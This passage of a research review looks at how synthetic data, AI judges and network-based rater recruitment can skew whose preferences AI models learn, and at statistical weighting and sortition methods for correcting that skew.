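When half of the training data is original, the minority's share of the model's answers settles at about 1.4% instead of disappearing. Its share of the training data settles at about 11%, roughly half its starting level. So keeping human data stops the decline but doesn't undo the loss that each round of training causes. If the models reproduced the mix in their training data, the minority's share would stay at about 20% in both columns.

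*Data Feedback Loops*, a theoretical and experimental study of models whose outputs later become training data, similarly found that the growth of bias depended closely on whether a model's outputs behaved like samples from its training data. A developer who wants to keep the skew from growing therefore has reason to check how a model generates its text, as well as how much of the training text is written by AI.

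### How much human data is enough?

Researchers broadly agree that training only on synthetic data is a bad idea. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes model collapse as inevitable in that case, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. Adding to old data instead of replacing them also helps. According to *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), keeping the real data as synthetic data accumulate can prevent a model's error from growing without limit.

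*Context Collapse* (2026) reports a more pessimistic theoretical result, a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because an error that never grows out of control may also stop shrinking. Neither result shows how the error is divided between groups.

An average can hide how gains and losses are divided among users, which is what matters for minorities. If a model gets slightly better for 95% of users and much worse for the other 5%, its overall error may hardly change. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* similarly warns that repeated training can gradually wear away a model's rarer abilities. Its example is school mathematics, so it is evidence that losses can be uneven, but not that they fall on any group of people.

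### Experiments on gender bias

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether repeatedly training a model on its own output makes social bias grow. They first trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided evenly among 28 professions. They then had the model generate the same number of biographies, trained it further on those, and repeated this for five rounds. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of real biographies; in the other, it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples.

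The bias test has the model choose a person's profession from two options and compares its accuracy for men and women in the same profession. A higher score in the table means a larger gap between the sexes. MMLU is a standard test of general knowledge.

| Round | Gender gap, continuing real openings | MMLU | Gender gap, writing from examples | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
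| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the model's general performance does. The first-round results support this conclusion, since the gap widened in both versions while the MMLU score barely changed in one and fell only slightly in the other. A developer who monitored only general performance could have missed the change.

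The gap didn't grow steadily in the later rounds. When the model wrote from examples, the gap returned almost to where it had started, perhaps because the model had become so poor that its mistakes about everyone were more similar. Its final MMLU score was close to chance. The gap also ended larger in the version that kept some human text in every biography, so preserving human text didn't prevent bias in this case.

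Some of the increase may not come from synthetic text, because training on the human biographies had already raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2 before the experiment's first synthetic round. Of the other measures of bias, one roughly doubled when the model continued real openings, but the model's preference for stereotyped sentences on another test fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%.

This was a harsh test, because the researchers discarded each round's synthetic biographies before generating new ones and didn't add the full human biographies back in. It also measured stereotypes about men and women, which a model can have without losing anyone's preferences about its answers. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) examines representation more directly. It found that including earlier models' outputs in later training data can reduce accuracy, fairness and the representation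 of minoritised groups, a term that refers to social standing rather than size. Both studies show that a skew can grow, but neither estimates how quickly it grows in the models that companies release.

### When AI judges replace human raters

Preference data can also come from an earlier model. A developer can ask an AI model, usually called a judge, which of two answers is better, and train on its choices instead of people's. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) attributes the growing interest in this method mainly to the high cost of human ratings. Developers can also use both sources, as one early system did by combining an AI's judgements about harmlessness with people's judgements about helpfulness.

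An AI judge isn't recruited through friends, so word of mouth among raters has no direct effect on its choices. Word of mouth can still affect those choices indirectly if the judge learned from data supplied by a skewed group of people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* points out that AI feedback moves important decisions away from the people who contribute data and toward the judge and whoever writes its instructions.

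AI judges can do well on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue, at much lower cost. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which strong judges agreed with human preferences in general chat more than 80% of the time.

But a judge can have high overall agreement with people and still never match a minority's preferences. Suppose 80% of people always prefer long answers and 20% always prefer short ones. A judge that always chose the long answer would agree with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, but never with anyone in the minority. The reward model's training data would then contain no examples of anyone preferring short answers, whereas data from 100 representative human raters would include the choices of 20 people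 who did. A developer could detect this by measuring agreement separately for each group.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) did measure it separately. The study used ratings from 971 people, who had judged how offensive, polite or intimate various English Reddit comments, workplace emails and Twitter posts were. For each text, it compared the probabilities that each of 23 open-weight models assigned to the possible ratings with the actual spread of ratings in each group of people.

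When not told whose view to take, the models matched college-educated people best. All the base models, which had only learned to continue text, also matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, as did most of the models trained further to follow instructions. In the instruction-trained models, the average gap between White and Black raters was equivalent to moving roughly a fifth of the ratings by one step on a five-point scale, about half the gap in the base models. The models matched men and women about equally well.

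Telling models to answer as a member of a missing group often made their ratings less representative of that group. When Occhipinti and colleagues told instruction-trained models to answer as a Black rater, the models' ratings moved further from those of Black raters on average. The effect was strongest for offensiveness. Black raters found the comments somewhat more offensive than the average rater did, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost identical to the average, yet the models gave higher offensiveness scores when told to answer as a woman.

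The same instructions helped base models for every group, so the later training may have introduced the problem. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall but were no better at taking on a group's view. These results cover only three tasks in English, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how the strongest current judges behave. Each text also had only about six ratings across all groups. Even so, the results fit the earlier finding that simulated survey respondents follow stereotypes too closely.

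### Judges that prefer familiar text

LLM judges also have their own preferences. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reports that they favour text they generated, and that later work linked this to how familiar the text is to them. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compared the qualities that AI models associate with popular answers to what users of online platforms engaged with. It found that the models' preferences could be consistent without matching people's, and that the models may give too much weight to an explicitly logical presentation. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) studied answers with references and likewise found that judges' preferences differed substantially from people's, and that superficial features such as an answer's length sometimes influenced the judges.

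A preference for familiar text could carry a skew from one generation to the next without any AI text reaching the web. If a developer trains a new model to score well with an old model as the judge, the new model's answers will tend to resemble the old model's. That style would then be familiar to a judge based on the new model. A community whose way of writing was already rare in the first model's data would be at a disadvantage each time. This is an inference from how judges behave, and these studies didn't track a minority's preferences through successive judges.

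Using several judges might help a little. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human ratings better than one large judge. But different families can share the same bias. The models Occhipinti and colleagues studied came from five families and had much the same racial default.

Combining the judge's ratings with some human ones is more promising. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method that uses a limited number of high-quality human ratings to correct many biased AI ratings. Its mathematical guarantees concern recovering the preferences of the people who supplied the human ratings. If few of those people belong to a minority, the method may remove the judge's bias but keep the human raters' bias.

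### How much of the web is already AI text?

The amount of AI text online affects how much human text future models will have to learn from. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The researchers ran AI-detection software on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, starting in January 2019. They corrected the results for the software's errors, partly by testing it on pages from before ChatGPT.

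Growth in the share of pages that contain AI text has also sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year after that. If the recent rate continued, the share would reach half by around the end of 2029.

AI text is least common on the best-connected sites. The researchers sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, three of which appear below.

| PageRank tier | Share of sites | Pages containing AI text |
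|---|---|---|
| Most central | 0.001% | 11.6% |
| Second most central | 0.009% | 13.2% |
| Least central | 90% | 27.5% |

The most central tier contains sites such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, while the least central includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Adjusting for language, page length and type of web address barely changed the difference between tiers, so these factors don't explain it. The two least central tiers accounted for about 79% of the overall rise.

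If homophily keeps a minority community's sites out of the centre of the web, those sites are among the pages where AI text is most common, which complicates any plan to sample more peripheral pages. But the study didn't identify communities. A dog-walking service and a minority group's local newspaper could be in the same tier and use AI very differently, so the 27.5% figure can't be applied to any particular community.

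About 33% of English-only pages contained AI text, compared with 17% of pages with no English. A community that writes in another language may therefore have less AI text mixed in with its own for now. However, detection was weaker on pages with no English, because the researchers could use only one of their two detectors on them.

AI editing can leave a person's view intact. Someone writing in a second language might use a chatbot to correct the grammar of an article that still expresses their own opinion. A future model could learn the opinion from that article but not the writer's usual wording. Losing the wording would matter more for a language variety such as African American Language, which filters already tend to remove, than for a political view that survives editing.

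The 24% also doesn't measure the share of AI text in any company's training data, because it counts pages rather than words, leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters, and describes the crawl before developers filter it. Filters could remove much of the AI text or favour it for being fluent. Developers can also keep using Common Crawl's older snapshots, which contain very little AI text. That would preserve human writing, as the research on model collapse recommends, but also any skew in those snapshots, which contain nothing communities have written since.

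## Can feedback gathered through a network be reweighted to match the population?

A developer whose raters don't match the target population can count some raters' answers more heavily than others'. This works well if everyone in the target population had some chance of becoming a rater and the developer knows roughly how those chances differed. Recruitment through friends often violates at least one of these conditions. Weighting also makes the result less precise, because it depends more on the few raters with large weights.

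### Weighting by the chance of selection

A person's inclusion probability is the chance that they end up in the sample. Suppose the company building the AI tutor gives each group A student a 1 in 10 chance of being selected and each group B student a 1 in 20 chance. It will get about 80 raters from group A and 10 from group B. If it counts each group A rater as 10 students and each group B rater as 20, the weighted totals will be about 800 and 200, which are the true sizes of the two groups.

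This is inverse-probability weighting, in which each rater's weight is 1 divided by their inclusion probability. The company can then estimate how many students prefer answer A:

share preferring A = total weight of raters who prefer A / total weight of all raters

Because the formula divides by the total weight, the company needs only the relative chances. Knowing that group B students were half as likely to be selected would be enough.

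Companies that find people through a network usually don't know even that much, but theory supplies the answer for one kind of selection, the random walk. A researcher starts with one person, moves to one of that person's friends at random, then to one of the friend's friends, and so on. If friendships are mutual and some chain of friends connects every pair of people, then after enough steps the chance that the walk is at a particular person is proportional to how many friends that person has. Someone with 20 friends comes up twice as often as someone with ten, so their answer should count half as much.

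### Respondent-driven sampling

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced respondent-driven sampling in 1997 to study groups that have no membership list, such as people who inject drugs. Researchers start with a few participants they already know, called seeds. Each seed gets a few coupons to give to other members of the group, and anyone who brings a coupon to the study can take part and gets coupons to hand out too. Participants earn a reward for taking part and another for each person they recruit. They also report how many members of the group they know. *Reducing Seed Bias in Respondent-Driven Sampling by Estimating Block Transition Probabilities* (Zhang, Rohe and Roch, 2018) cites a review that counted more than 460 such studies in 69 countries.

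The limit on coupons stops a few popular people from recruiting most of the sample, and it makes the recruitment chains longer. Researchers hope that after many rounds of recruits, called waves, the makeup of the sample no longer depends on who the seeds were.

In 2008, Volz and Heckathorn proposed treating this process as a random walk and weighting each participant by 1 divided by their number of contacts:

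share preferring A = sum of 1/contacts over raters who prefer A / sum of 1/contacts over all raters

The growth model with a 20% minority shows how the formula works. A long random walk through that network lands on a minority member about 16% of the time. As in the earlier example of a divided population, suppose 90% of the majority and 10% of the minority prefer answer A, so 74% of the population prefers it. Of 1,000 raters found by the walk, about 838 will be from the majority and 162 from the minority, and 77% of all the raters will choose A.

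To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose everyone has their group's average number of links, which is 20.95 for the majority and 16.2 for the minority. The majority's weights then add up to 838 / 20.95 = 40, and the minority's to 162 / 16.2 = 10. That restores the minority's 20% share, and the estimate becomes

(40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 50 = 74%

The calculation doesn't use anyone's group membership, so it would also correct for a group the developer hadn't thought to ask about, provided the group was under-represented only because its members had fewer contacts.

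To apply the same weights when fitting a reward model, a developer can multiply each comparison's contribution to the fit by the rater's weight. The next table shows the effect on the trained model, assuming a penalty weight of 0.5 and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often.

| Source of the ratings | Choices for A | How often the trained model gives B |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, unweighted | 77% | 8% |
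| Random walk, weighted by contacts | 74% | 11% |
| Best-connected 1% only | 86% | 3% |

Correcting the random walk makes a fairly small difference because its sample wasn't very skewed. The sample is much more skewed if the developer takes only the best-connected 1% of people, about 5% of whom belong to the minority. Weighting those people by their contacts doesn't correct this, because the other 99% of the population had no chance of selection.

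### Which ways of following links can a developer correct?

The random-walk correction has worked well in at least one large real network. For *A Walk in Facebook* (2009), Gjoka, Kurant and colleagues wrote programs that moved from profile to profile along friendships. To check the results, they also drew Facebook ID numbers at random and kept those that belonged to real users, which gave every user an equal chance of being selected.

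They compared four methods. The first was a plain random walk, and the second was the same walk with weights applied afterwards, as in the Volz-Heckathorn formula. The third corrected the walk along the way by sometimes rejecting a move to a user with more friends. The fourth was a breadth-first search, which collects all of one user's friends, then all of those friends' friends, and so on.

The plain walk and the breadth-first search both greatly over-represented popular users. *On the bias of BFS* (2010) reports that users in these Facebook samples averaged more than three times as many friends as users in the random sample. Both corrected walks gave estimates close to the true values, and Gjoka and colleagues found that weighting the sample afterwards was more efficient.

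Breadth-first search is much harder to correct. *On the bias of BFS* derived weights for it by assuming that links are random apart from how many each person has. Facebook friendships don't fit that assumption, because two friends of the same person are often friends with each other, and the corrected results were significantly worse than those for the random walk. A company that asks each rater to refer everyone they know is doing something close to a breadth-first search. It might get more raters, but it would know less about how likely each of them was to be selected.

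The Facebook test was also easier than recruiting people, because a program can read a user's whole friend list and pick a friend at random, and the user can't refuse to take part. Gjoka and colleagues warn that one-way links, such as follows on Twitter, change the problem significantly. On the music site Last.fm, the friendship network was so fragmented that a walk along it would have missed many users.

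Another comparison of sampling methods reached a conclusion that seems to favour random walks even without weights. Wagner, Singer and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling from Social Networks with Attributes*, grew networks of 10,000 nodes with the model from Karimi and colleagues, usually with a 20% minority. They sampled each network in four ways:

- Node sampling picks people at random.
- Edge sampling picks links at random and takes the people at both ends.
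- Snowball sampling picks a person at random and adds everyone within two steps, then repeats this from a new person if it needs more.
- Random-walk sampling follows links one at a time, with a 15% chance at each step of jumping to a random person.

The random walk was the most accurate overall, and node and snowball sampling were the least accurate when the groups differed in size and people tended to link across groups. For instance, in a moderately heterophilic network, the minority held close to 80% of the top 100 places by number of links, but about 40% in random samples of 10% of the people. The errors were smaller in homophilic networks, where the samples sometimes made a small minority look more prominent than it was.

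However, Wagner and colleagues counted a sample as accurate if it preserved the groups' positions in the network's own ranking, so an accurate sample of a skewed network is also skewed. A developer usually wants to estimate what the whole population prefers. The random walk did well partly because it favours well-connected people, which is a fault for that purpose. Picking people at random is the best of the four methods for such an estimate because everyone has the same chance of being chosen.

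Their results on snowball sampling are more worrying for a developer who relies on word of mouth. In a very homophilic network, a snowball sample that starts in one group may never leave it, even if the groups are equally large. But the errors were small in a Slovakian social network where the minority was the oldest 19% of users, even though about 92% of friendships were between users in the same age group.

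### When the assumptions fail

Respondent-driven sampling makes more assumptions than a program crawling Facebook, because participants decide whom to recruit. Gile and Handcock (2018), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, list the assumptions behind the Volz-Heckathorn formula and test several of them with simulations based on an American study of people who inject drugs. Each simulated population had 1,000 people with about seven contacts each, and 20% of the people were infected. Two infected people were five times as likely to know each other as an infected and an uninfected person. The standard sample started with ten seeds and stopped at 500 people, and each participant received two coupons for recruiting others.

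When the seeds were chosen without regard to infection and the other conditions were favourable, the estimates were about right on average. The next table shows what happened when particular assumptions failed.

| Assumption | Result when it failed |
|---|---|
| There are enough waves | If all the seeds came from one group, four waves left more bias than six |
| Homophily is weak | Stronger homophily multiplied the variance by 3.5, even with unbiased seeds, and increased the bias from one-sided seeds |
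| People recruit their contacts at random | If infected contacts were 20% more likely to be recruited, the estimates were too high whatever the seeds |
| The sample is a small part of the population | If infected people had three times as many contacts and 95% of the population took part, every estimate was less than half the true figure |

The formula therefore works worst when correction is most needed, because strong homophily makes the choice of seeds matter for more waves. Gile (2010), in *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation*, notes that real studies often have five waves or fewer.

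Starting recruitment with the minority caused more bias in these simulations than starting with the majority. Both groups had the same number of contacts per person, so the smaller group's contacts were more concentrated inside it than chance would produce, and recruitment chains took longer to leave it. A company that recruited all its first raters from a minority to help that group could end up with too many raters from it.

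The early waves depend most on the seeds. Dropping the seeds and the first wave removed almost all the bias, but dropping more waves brought it back in the opposite direction, because nobody can join twice. Suppose 20 infected seeds each recruit two people, those recruits do the same, and all of them are infected. The seeds and first two waves then use up 140 of the 200 infected people. That leaves only 60 for the later waves to recruit, so a sample of only those waves includes few infected people.

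The last row of the table matters less for a developer trying to represent a whole country, because the raters would be a tiny part of its population. It could matter for a small language community where a large fraction of the suitable people become raters. If everyone takes part, everyone has the same inclusion probability, so weighting by contacts introduces an error. Gile proposed weights that adjust for how much of the population has already taken part. These weights become equal as the sample approaches the whole population, but the researcher has to know or guess the population's size.

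Gile and Handcock didn't simulate people misreporting how many contacts they have, but the earlier example shows how much such errors can matter. If everyone reported half their true number, the error would cancel out. If only the minority did so, its weights would double, raising its share of the total weight from 20% to 33% and lowering the estimate for answer A from 74% to 63%. People may also count the wrong contacts. A lawyer looking for rating work might know 200 other lawyers but be willing to refer only five of them.

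One-way relationships cause a similar problem. Thousands of people may list a well-known writer as a contact, even though the writer knows few of them personally. The number of contacts the writer reports would then be a poor guide to how likely the writer was to receive a referral.

### Can better formulas solve this?

Researchers have proposed several other estimators, each intended to relax an assumption. In *The Effect of Differential Recruitment, Non-response and Non-recruitment on Estimators*, Tomas and Gile (2010) compared five of them when participants favoured certain contacts, some people who received coupons didn't respond, or some participants recruited nobody. None was consistently the best. A developer would therefore need to know how recruitment had gone wrong before choosing an estimator.

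One promising approach uses the pattern of referrals as well as the number of contacts. Zhang, Rohe and Roch point out that researchers can learn the sizes of groups from how often each group refers people to the other. With two groups whose members have the same number of contacts on average, the formula is

group B's share = A's rate of referring B / (A's rate of referring B + B's rate of referring A)

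The school example shows why this can help. With strong homophily, group B's share of the raters rose only from 5% in the starting group to 11% after five rounds of referrals. If the company combined equal numbers of raters from the starting group and each of the five rounds, group B would make up about 8% of the raters, and 83% of all raters would choose answer A. The Volz-Heckathorn formula would leave the 83% unchanged, because everyone has ten friends and so gets the same weight.

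But group A students refer someone from group B 2% of the time, and group B students refer someone from group A 8% of the time. The formula gives group B's true share, 2 / (2 + 8) = 20%. Weighting each group's answers by these estimated shares brings the figure for answer A back to 74%. If the groups had different numbers of contacts, the method would also adjust for that.

Zhang, Rohe and Roch proved that, under certain conditions, the error of this method shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the sample size, which isn't always true of the Volz-Heckathorn formula. The conditions include a dense network and groups that are each a substantial share of the population. A developer would also have to record which group each rater belongs to and who referred whom.

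The method could still be unreliable when the minority is small. If 80 group B raters each referred one person, only about six of those referrals would go to group A. If chance reduced that number to four, the estimated share of group B would rise from 20% to about 29%.

*Network Model-Assisted Inference from Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (2018) uses simulation to correct for biased seeds. The method builds artificial networks with the homophily estimated from the sample, simulates recruitment from the actual mix of seeds, and uses how often each kind of person is recruited to estimate inclusion probabilities. In simulated tests, this removed bias that older formulas left, but it requires the population's size and a reasonably accurate model of the network.

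### A test in 25 Ugandan villages

In practice, recruitment can go wrong for reasons that have little to do with how many people someone knows. McCreesh, Copas and colleagues (2013), in *Respondent Driven Sampling*, studied 2,402 male heads of household in rural Uganda. A census had already recorded their age, religion, tribe and wealth, so the researchers could compare the sample with those records.

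Ten seeds led to a sample of 927 men, which was representative in most respects but had too few younger and wealthier men. Neither of the two standard weighting methods improved the estimates.

Young men and wealthier men were underrepresented for different reasons. The odds of being offered a coupon were 0.42 times as high for men in their twenties as for men aged 50 or over. Interviews suggested that local people didn't think of young unmarried men as heads of household, even when the census listed them as such. Wealthier men were less likely to turn up after receiving a coupon, possibly because the reward was worth only about $1, in soap, salt or school notebooks.

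McCreesh and colleagues therefore added a second weight to account for who turned up. For example, if a group received 20% of the coupons but supplied 15% of the recruits, its members would count a third more. This reduced the typical error in the estimates by 38% for wealth, 29% for tribe and 19% for religion. It made almost no difference to the estimates of age, because most of the young men had not received coupons.

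An AI marketplace could make a similar correction if it recorded whom it invited as well as who did the work. This might correct for people who were put off by low pay or an interview with an AI, but not for people nobody thought to refer. People's chances of being recruited would also be harder to estimate under Mercor's referral scheme than in respondent-driven sampling, because Mercor's referrers can bring in large numbers of strangers.

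Online recruitment has produced better results at a large university. Gile and Handcock describe a study that recruited students there through e-mail referrals and web surveys. Most of its confidence intervals included the true figures for the student body, although there were signs that students didn't choose whom to refer at random. Students at one university are probably better connected to one another than the potential raters of an AI model are.

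Researchers can look for some of these problems without a census. *Evaluation of respondent-driven sampling in seven studies of people who use drugs* checked recruitment among 2,842 people in rural parts of the United States. Among other methods, it used plots to check whether an estimate had stopped changing as more people joined, and whether chains from different seeds were converging on different estimates. A developer that knew who had referred each rater could draw the same plots for preferences between AI answers.

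### Graph-Preference Learning

*Graph-Preference Learning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applies this kind of weighting to AI feedback. It is motivated by the concern that people better connected to the platforms that collect feedback may have too much influence on a model. The connections it covers can be social, institutional or geographic, or come from using the same platform.

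The method takes people's choices between pairs of AI answers, along with information about how those people are related. It adjusts how much each person's choices count so that the preference model better reflects a target population the developer has chosen. In experiments with simulated networks and language-model preference data, the method recovered the target population's preferences more accurately and reduced performance differences between language groups.

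This supports using network information to improve a preference model. The paper's summary gives the direction of the improvements but not their size, and simulated networks can't show how skewed a real company's raters are. The result for language groups is also ambiguous evidence about homophily, because a company's hiring rules may be what makes speakers of a language scarce among its raters. Giving the available speakers more weight could help that language group whatever the cause of the scarcity.

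A company using such a method would need to know who its raters are connected to. Collecting lists of their contacts would raise privacy concerns, which respondent-driven sampling reduces by using coupons instead of names.

### Weighting groups to their known sizes

A developer that knows the groups' true sizes doesn't need any information about the network. Post-stratification gives each group a total weight equal to its share of the target population:

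estimate = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × average answer among its raters)

Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the population but only five of 100 raters, the same share as in the best-connected 1% of the growth-model network. Each minority rater gets a weight of 20 / 5 = 4, and each majority rater gets 80 / 95, or about 0.84. If the raters have the same preferences as the rest of their groups, estimated support for answer A falls from 86% to the correct 74%.

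The cost is a less precise estimate, which statisticians often express as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The effective sample size here is 100² / (5 × 4² + 95 × 0.84²), or about 68. If opinions vary equally within each group, the weighted sample is about as precise as 68 raters chosen in the right proportions. With only one minority rater, whose weight would be 20, the effective sample size would be about 22.

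Weighting is worthwhile in this case, even though it means losing a third of the sample. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate, would be 3.0 percentage points in a proportional sample of 100 and 3.6 in the weighted one. Without weighting, the estimate would be wrong by 12 points, even with 10,000 raters.

However, the effective sample size describes the estimate for the whole population. The estimate for the minority still comes from five people. If 10% of the minority prefer answer A, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will. If one does, the estimate is 20%, twice the true figure. The standard error is about 13 percentage points, and reweighting cannot reduce it. This is a particular problem for methods such as MaxMin-RLHF, which rely on estimates of each group's preferences.

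Post-stratification also assumes that the raters in a group resemble the members who weren't sampled. The best-connected members of a minority may know more people in the majority and share more of their tastes. If 40% of these well-connected members prefer answer A, compared with 10% of the minority as a whole, weighting gives an estimate of 80% for the whole population. The weighted sample would have the right share of minority members but still understate how much the minority disagrees with the majority.

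Weighting by sex alone wouldn't correct for a shortage of Black women among the raters, but dividing people by more characteristics leaves fewer raters in each group and produces larger weights.

### Choosing what to weight towards

The choice of target population can matter more than the details of the weighting. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) tried several sets of weights on a survey of people who use AI assistants. The sets designed to represent AI users produced estimates close to one another and to the unweighted ones.

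Weighting the same people to resemble the general population moved the estimates by 3.6 percentage points on average. The share who mainly used ChatGPT fell from 58% to 52%, and the share who mainly used Gemini rose from 25% to about 31%. The published figures imply a sample of about 2,000, which the weighting reduced to an effective size of about 620.

The survey treats the general population as the wrong target, which makes sense for a study of the market for AI assistants. A developer that wants its model to suit the public might have good reason to choose that target, but weighting wouldn't make AI users representative of the public. An older person who uses a chatbot every day can receive extra weight because the sample has too few older people, yet may want quite different things from older people who have never tried one.

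### People with no chance of selection

Inverse-probability weighting can't account for people whose probability of inclusion is zero, because there are no answers from them to weight. Such people include those in countries where a company doesn't hire, those without internet access, and members of any group with no links to the people already taking part.

On Mechanical Turk, for example, the largest connected cluster held only about a tenth of the workers whom Yin and colleagues mapped. If referrals could travel only along the reported links, a chain that started in that cluster would never reach the other workers, however many waves it ran, and respondent-driven sampling would at best represent the cluster.

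Post-stratification could make the resulting sample look much more representative than it was. A researcher could count each of the cluster's 44 or so international workers as about 28 people and match their overall share exactly. But those 44 were the ones with ties to a mostly American group, and the researcher would be assuming that the other 1,202 international workers agreed with them.

Gile and Handcock recommend sampling disconnected groups separately, then combining the results if another source gives the groups' sizes. For Mechanical Turk, that would mean finding new seeds among the workers outside the main cluster. Most of those workers had no reported links, so researchers would have to reach each one directly, for instance through a task open to everyone or a randomly selected panel.

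## Can better recruitment and web sampling prevent the skew?

Reweighting can't supply answers from people nobody asked, so developers have to deal with some of the skew while they collect the data. They have good methods for making a group of raters match a population on measured characteristics, but the evidence that this changes the finished model is weaker. For web text, the most relevant experiment measured how capable a model became but not whose writing it learned from.

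### Choosing raters by lot

Sortition means choosing a decision-making group by lot, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes two stages. Organisers first invite a large random sample of the population, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. A lottery then draws a panel from the pool that meets quotas, such as exactly 50 women among 100 members. Because the invitations are random, a person who knows nobody involved is as likely to get one as anyone else. The quotas correct for some groups accepting more often than others.

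*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies the lottery stage to AI feedback. Its method, Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), takes an existing pool of raters and sets up a lottery over panels that meet the quotas. The lottery's odds give the rater least likely to be selected the highest possible chance, then do the same for the next least likely, and so on. Raters with the same characteristics get the same chance.

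Suppose 90 students from group A and 10 from group B volunteer to rate the AI tutor's answers, and the company wants a panel of 20 that includes four from group B. Each group B volunteer then has a 40% chance of being selected, compared with about 18% for each group A volunteer.

In the "hard panel" version, the developer draws one panel and trains only on its members' ratings. The "soft panel" keeps everyone's ratings but weights each rater by their chance of selection:

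soft-panel loss = sum over raters of (chance of selection × rater's average loss) / panel size

The loss measures how badly the model fits a rater's choices. Averaging it for each rater first stops people who supplied many ratings from counting more. Sana and colleagues proved that the soft-panel loss equals the average hard-panel loss over all the panels the lottery might draw. In the school example, group B's ten raters have a combined weight of 4 out of 20, the same as under post-stratification. The lottery is more useful when several characteristics have to be matched, because it needs only the population share for each one, not for every combination.

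### What the panel changed

Sana and colleagues tested DemPO on the PRISM dataset, using 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age to match the population of American adults. The largest panel that came within 10% of every target share had 145 members, so this hard panel used only about a tenth of the raters and comparisons.

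The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on different selections of the data and tested the resulting models against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

| Training data | Raters | Average win rate against the other models |
|---|---|---|
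| Hard panel | 145 | 61.5% |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 53.0% |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 50.1% |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 48.2% |
| No fine-tuning | none | 37.2% |

In direct comparisons, the hard panel beat the full PRISM dataset 61.8% of the time and the soft panel beat it 52.0% of the time. The ranking was the same for smaller models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

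It is hard to credit representation with the hard panel's large lead. By the researchers' own proof, the soft panel stands for the average hard panel, yet it did much worse. The difference could come from the particular 145 people in the one panel they drew. It could also come from the training schedule, since every model received the same number of updates and the hard panel's model therefore saw each comparison about 20 times, compared with twice for all of PRISM. (It still came first when Sana and colleagues shortened its training.)

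The soft panel's small gain may have come from equalising raters' influence rather than from demographic weighting. Both panels gave raters equal influence before applying any demographic weights, whereas unweighted training gave more influence to people who supplied more comparisons. A baseline that gave raters equal influence and ignored demographics would have separated the effects of equal influence and demographic weighting.

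The principles also came from a vote, so a model that follows them well may only reflect the majority's preferences. The answers in PRISM may also have limited what a model could learn from any panel. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that four standard training methods did poorly at learning certain values from PRISM because the answers raters compared were too alike. Asking one model for varied answers worked much better than collecting answers from 21 models.

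The choice of target population is another weak point. The panel roughly matched American adults on religion and education, but only 56 of its 145 members lived in the United States, and another 27 lived in Britain. DemPO also did not invite people at random, so people who had never joined a crowdwork platform could not be selected.

### Why quotas fall short

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues ordered two representative samples from Prolific, one of 300 people in the United States and one of 300 people in Britain. If places for a group such as people over 65 took too long to fill, Prolific gave those places to other people. The American sample ended up with too many White and middle-aged participants.

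Kirk and colleagues tried to correct the skew afterwards by dropping people from over-represented groups. That reduced the American sample from 297 eligible people to 230, and some groups' shares were still off by about seven percentage points. They couldn't add any Asian women aged 45 to 54, because the sample had none. They also note that a smaller sample may be less representative on characteristics that nobody measured.

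Quotas that match each characteristic separately, as DemPO's do, can also miss combinations of characteristics. *In your own words* (2026), a survey about identity, notes that Prolific doesn't support joint quotas. A company that recruits 100 students, with quotas of 20 from group B and 50 girls, could meet both quotas without recruiting any group B girls.

*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) reports that people often drop out of citizens' assemblies on or around the first day, which can leave a balanced panel unrepresentative. It proposes choosing a panel that can lose some members and still come close to its quotas.

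### Oversampling small groups

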